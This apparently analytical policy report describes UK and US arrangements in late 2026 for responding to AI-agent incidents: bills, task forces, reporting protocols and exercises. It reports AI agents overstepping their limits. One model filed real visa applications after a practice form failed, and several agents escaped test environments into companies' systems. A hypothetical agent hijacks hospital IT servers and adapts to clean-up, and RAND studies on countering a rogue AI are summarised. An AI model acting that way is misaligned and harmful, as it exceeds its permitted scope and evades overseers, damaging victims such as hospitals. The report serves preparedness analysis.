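A hospital can plan for a week without its cloud provider, but if an AI agent caused the failure, the hospital can't shut the agent down or find out whose it is. Governments and developers have to do that, and as of early December 2026 most of the arrangements for doing so had been promised but not put in place.

| Measure | Danger it answers | Who acts | Position in early December 2026 |
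|---|---|---|---|
| UK pilots that use AI to find flaws in government systems | Attackers using AI to exploit old weaknesses | Government, with the NCSC | Operating; expansion announced |
| UK response plan for AI agents | Loss of control | AISI and the NCSC | In preparation |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Attacks on essential services | Operators of those services | Before Parliament |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Hostile states and criminal hackers | Cabinet Office | Unpublished; due 9 December |
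| AI Cabinet Committee | AI outpacing human control | Prime Minister | Announced |
| Manchester Compact | AI outpacing human control | G20 governments | Proposed for November 2027 |
| US incident-response practices | Agents acting outside their tests | AI developers | Published; voluntary |
| US reporting protocol | Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Pentagon's technology chief | In preparation |
| US risk report | Cyber, biological and control risks | President's science advisers | Commissioned |
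| Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee | Rivals' progress towards human-level AI | Defence leaders | Report due 31 January 2027 |

### Britain's October package

The UK government announced a group of measures on 12 October 2026. Two pilots, the part already working, used frontier AI to search government systems for weaknesses and helped officials find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The total doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many remain. Still, the work is useful even if the NCSC has overestimated the threat from AI, because an ordinary criminal could have exploited the same flaws.

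AISI and the NCSC were also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. The government promised to look at how organisations could report near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. One example is an agent that leaves its test environment but does no damage. Near misses show planners where controls fail before anyone gets hurt.

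Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the package for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as hospitals and power companies. This is her most important point, because a victim can report what happened to its network but usually cannot explain what an AI agent was doing there. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* also treats readiness as unfinished work.

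ITPro reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a major cyber attack like a recent breach of Australian healthcare was "likely, if not inevitable". A planner could not turn this into a likelihood score, because "likely" and "inevitable" imply very different probabilities and he gave no date.

### The Bill and the action plan

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the main British measure with legal force. According to 10 Downing Street, it would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October ministers said they would also explore using the Bill to address loss of control over AI.

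The new rules do not cover government services. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, ministers promised an amendment that would commit them to review whether to include those services.

The Bill is also late. It took more than four years to reach Parliament, and enforcement is unlikely before 2028, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC forecasts that a ransomware gang will probably have used AI-powered malware against critical infrastructure by then.

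The government has delayed the National Cyber Action Plan several times. It first meant to publish the plan by the end of 2025, then in July 2026, then in mid-November. Downing Street gave the date as 9 December, but on 3 December the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* said only "later this month". Martin understands that the plan's three pillars are Threat, Growth and Resilience, and reports that the important details will be in the timetable for carrying them out.

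Ministers have already revealed one part of the plan, a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The ban is meant to make these organisations less attractive to criminals, but it would need a new National Security Bill, which ministers plan to introduce next year. A hospital that could no longer pay for the return of its data would depend entirely on its backups. Medium and large businesses would have to report ransomware attacks. The Cabinet Office promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and respond to attacks.

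The government has moved faster on funding than on legislation. Besides the funding for AISI and the National Agentic Security Unit, the October Budget provided £70 million for an NCSC centre that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities. It also provided £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, which NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes as a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". According to techUK, the NCSC will supply the platform and data, and industry will build the defensive tools. The full programme is due to take five years, so the funding doesn't mean the defences exist yet.

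A House of Lords committee on national resilience found in November that Britain was dangerously underprepared for crises that spread from one sector to another. It said the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, Martin reported. Officials replied that they had done a substantial amount of work despite the delays. Both claims could be true, since departments can do a lot of work without finishing a plan that a hospital can use.

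### Burnham's committee and compact

The AI Cabinet Committee that Burnham announced after receiving the AISI letter is supposed to manage AI's risks and help the country benefit from it. Because the Prime Minister chairs the committee, it should be able to settle disputes between departments. In its statement, 10 Downing Street did not explain how the committee will divide work with the Prime Minister's existing AI Taskforce, or which would take charge in an emergency.

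Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

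The leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Models' cyber capabilities could grow for another year before then, and The Straits Times reported that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait that long to act. The compact has no announced means of enforcement, and it needs the support of the United States, where the leading developers are based and the president is hostile to new rules.

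### The American task force

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named using his preferred term for AI, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. He also oversees the agencies behind the Annual Threat Assessment, so the force should have ready access to secret intelligence about what adversaries are doing with AI.

Trump told the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The 2026 assessment had the same priority, and Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". The force must also reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). It may have to coordinate an emergency response, and these conditions could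 make that harder.

The White House's AI task force has 120 days to finish its work. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts them from 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, which would make the deadline 12 February 2027. If the 120 days run from the day Trump created the task force, the deadline is 1 February.

At that first meeting, the force commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". David Sacks is leading the study, and the force has separate committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The report could fill the Annual Threat Assessment's gaps on biological weapons and autonomy.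 But the advisers are not an intelligence agency, and it is not yet clear whether they will use the probability terms American analysts use.

The Pentagon has a separate body for longer-term questions, the AI Futures Steering Committee. Congress told the defence secretary to set it up by 1 April 2026 in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as its chairs. The committee is to forecast where AI is heading, including towards artificial general intelligence, study what adversaries are doing and propose how the armed forces should adopt and control such systems. Its mandate covers strategy and does not make it responsible for handling an incident.

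### Getting developers to report

The force's first case began when Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

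The force then told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is designing the reporting system. It should give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to a White House account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Participants at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the same account.

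"Immediately" could be counted from when the agent acts, when a log records the action or when somebody reads the log, and in the visa case these moments may have been months apart. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that in several other breakouts, developers made the facts public weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A useful protocol would have to specify which moment counts and how closely developers must watch their own agents.

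On 12 November, Michael reported progress on national reporting standards, but they were still unfinished. Clayton has said the task force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. In the meantime, NIST, the NSA and CISA have published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training of advanced models. In July the White House also announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about flaws found by AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

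Much of this sharing relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that monitor their networks for threats and exchange what they find. CNA reported that the law would expire in December 2026. If Congress lets it lapse, lawyers may advise companies to share less, even though the government is asking for more information.

The AI companies that signed the voluntary White House accord in September have agreed that by 31 December they will form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for detecting models that enter systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also promised to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps could help a developer notice an escaped agent sooner, but the companies will largely decide for themselves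 how demanding the standards are.

### Exercises and preparedness studies

CISA held the US government's first table-top exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024 and another that September. In a table-top exercise, participants talk through their response to an invented emergency as an organiser reveals new facts. Government officials and technology companies took part, and CISA used what it learned to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how they could share information voluntarily. Both exercises took place long before AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests run by the agents' developers.

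*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes a RAND exercise closer to the events of 2026. Players took the roles of senior American officials facing a wave of serious cyber attacks, without knowing at first who or what was behind them. Attribution proved central, because officials would respond quite differently to a hostile state than to AI agents that nobody controls. The Hugging Face breach later raised the same question of who or what was responsible. An exercise with a small group of players can identify questions that officials would be unable to answer, but it cannot show how likely such an attack is or how real officials would behave.

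Another RAND study, Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considered three last resorts against an AI system that had already spread around the world: a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised software or AI that would hunt down the rogue system. None looked dependable, and the first two would do enormous damage themselves. Its findings support stopping an agent early, while it is still running on a few computers whose owners are known.

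Because planners cannot rehearse every version of an AI emergency, LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) recommends that the government keep a reserve of specialists it can call in quickly, rather than prepare only for a fixed set of scenarios. The paper lists eight groups of specialists, including model testers, forensic investigators and experts on how AI agents interact. The reserve would help only if these people had contracts and security clearances before the emergency. The American government has struggled to hire technical specialists even outside emergencies.

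Britain is developing a scheme called Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS) to check the quality of companies that test organisations' defences by imitating hackers. techUK reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) planned to launch a basic version by the end of 2026. A hospital group could use such a test to find out whether its staff could spot an intruder, but the test would not show whether the government could trace an AI agent back to its developer.

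### One incident, from detection to recovery

A hypothetical incident shows where the current emergency arrangements would work and where they would stall. A developer in California is testing an agent's hacking skills when a faulty setting gives the agent access to the real internet. It breaks into a British company that runs IT systems for 30 hospitals and takes over the company's servers to get more computing power. The hospitals lose their appointment systems and test results.

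The company's engineers notice the intrusion a day later. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover companies like this one, but its 24-hour reporting rule is not yet in force. The engineers may call the NCSC at once or wait for legal advice.

The response then stalls because investigators don't know who is responsible for the attack. They would probably suspect a ransomware gang and, when no ransom demand arrived, a hostile state. The evidence that would correct them is in the developer's logs. After Hugging Face disclosed its breach, OpenAI took four days to work out that its own agents were responsible. The American reporting protocol might eventually reveal such facts sooner, but the White House has described it as a way to warn the American government, so American officials would still have to tell the British government.

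If the company takes one day to notice the attack and one to report it, and the developer needs four more to recognise its own agent, the delay before anyone knows whom to call is

1 + 1 + 4 = 6 days.

The Bill's deadline limits only the second of these numbers. Cutting the deadline from 24 hours to one hour would save less than a day, while an alarm that alerted the developer as soon as its agent left the test could save nearly all six days.

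Containment may also stall. The developer can switch off the agent on its own computers, but the owner of each hijacked server must find and stop any copies the agent has started there. The Bill would give British ministers new powers, though probably not over a developer in California. With such a company, they would have to rely on its goodwill or on help from the US government.

Patient care is better protected, because the hospitals can follow their general plans for losing their computers without waiting for the investigation. But neighbouring hospitals that use the same company could not take extra patients.

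Recovery would take longest, because the company would have to rebuild its servers and make sure no copy of the agent remains. That is harder than removing ordinary malware if the agent can notice the clean-up and adapt. The National Agentic Security Unit might eventually supply the experts, but so far the government has only provided money to establish it.

It is also unclear who would pay. The British government plans to consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Clayton has said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk. He expects the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department to enforce this, but it is not either agency's job to compensate British victims such as hospitals.

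### Planning on weak evidence

The best reason to plan before the evidence is strong is that preparation takes time. Suppose a new law takes 24 months to come into force, and clear evidence of a danger appears only six months before the first serious incident. Ministers would have to start

24 − 6 = 18 months

before the evidence is clear. The figures are invented, but the real delays to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill have been longer. Governments without a plan also tend to improvise, as American officials did when they restricted Fable 5 in June.

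OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also argues that governments should require developers, and the firms that host and deploy models, to secure the systems they control. OpenAI believes defenders have a brief advantage over attackers and should use it. The company has an interest in such rules because a large developer can afford to comply more easily than a small rival, but its support still weakens the claim that any such rule would be unworkable.

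One reasonable objection, raised by the Tony Blair Institute, is that governments may fall behind if they concentrate only on AI's dangers and fail to use it themselves. Blair wrote that countries that miss major technological revolutions suffer "profound and compounding disadvantage", according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). Trump has made a similar argument about regulation and competition with China. A second objection is that a detailed plan for the wrong emergency can do harm, because officials may follow it after it no longer fits the facts.

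Warnings can also alarm people without helping them. In a YouGov poll cited by The National, one in three people in Britain named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 15% a year earlier. Narayan gave more practical advice in December, when he told people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", as Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. A second account is just as useful in a bank outage unrelated to AI, such as one caused by a faulty software update.

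These objections are strongest against measures that slow AI development or that work only in one unlikely scenario. They apply much less to a round-the-clock contact at every major developer, logs that let a company recognise its own agents, and regular exercises that include foreign governments. These cost little and would be worth having even for ordinary cyber attacks. A ban on developing certain models would need much better evidence about how likely loss of control is, because a mistake would do far more harm.
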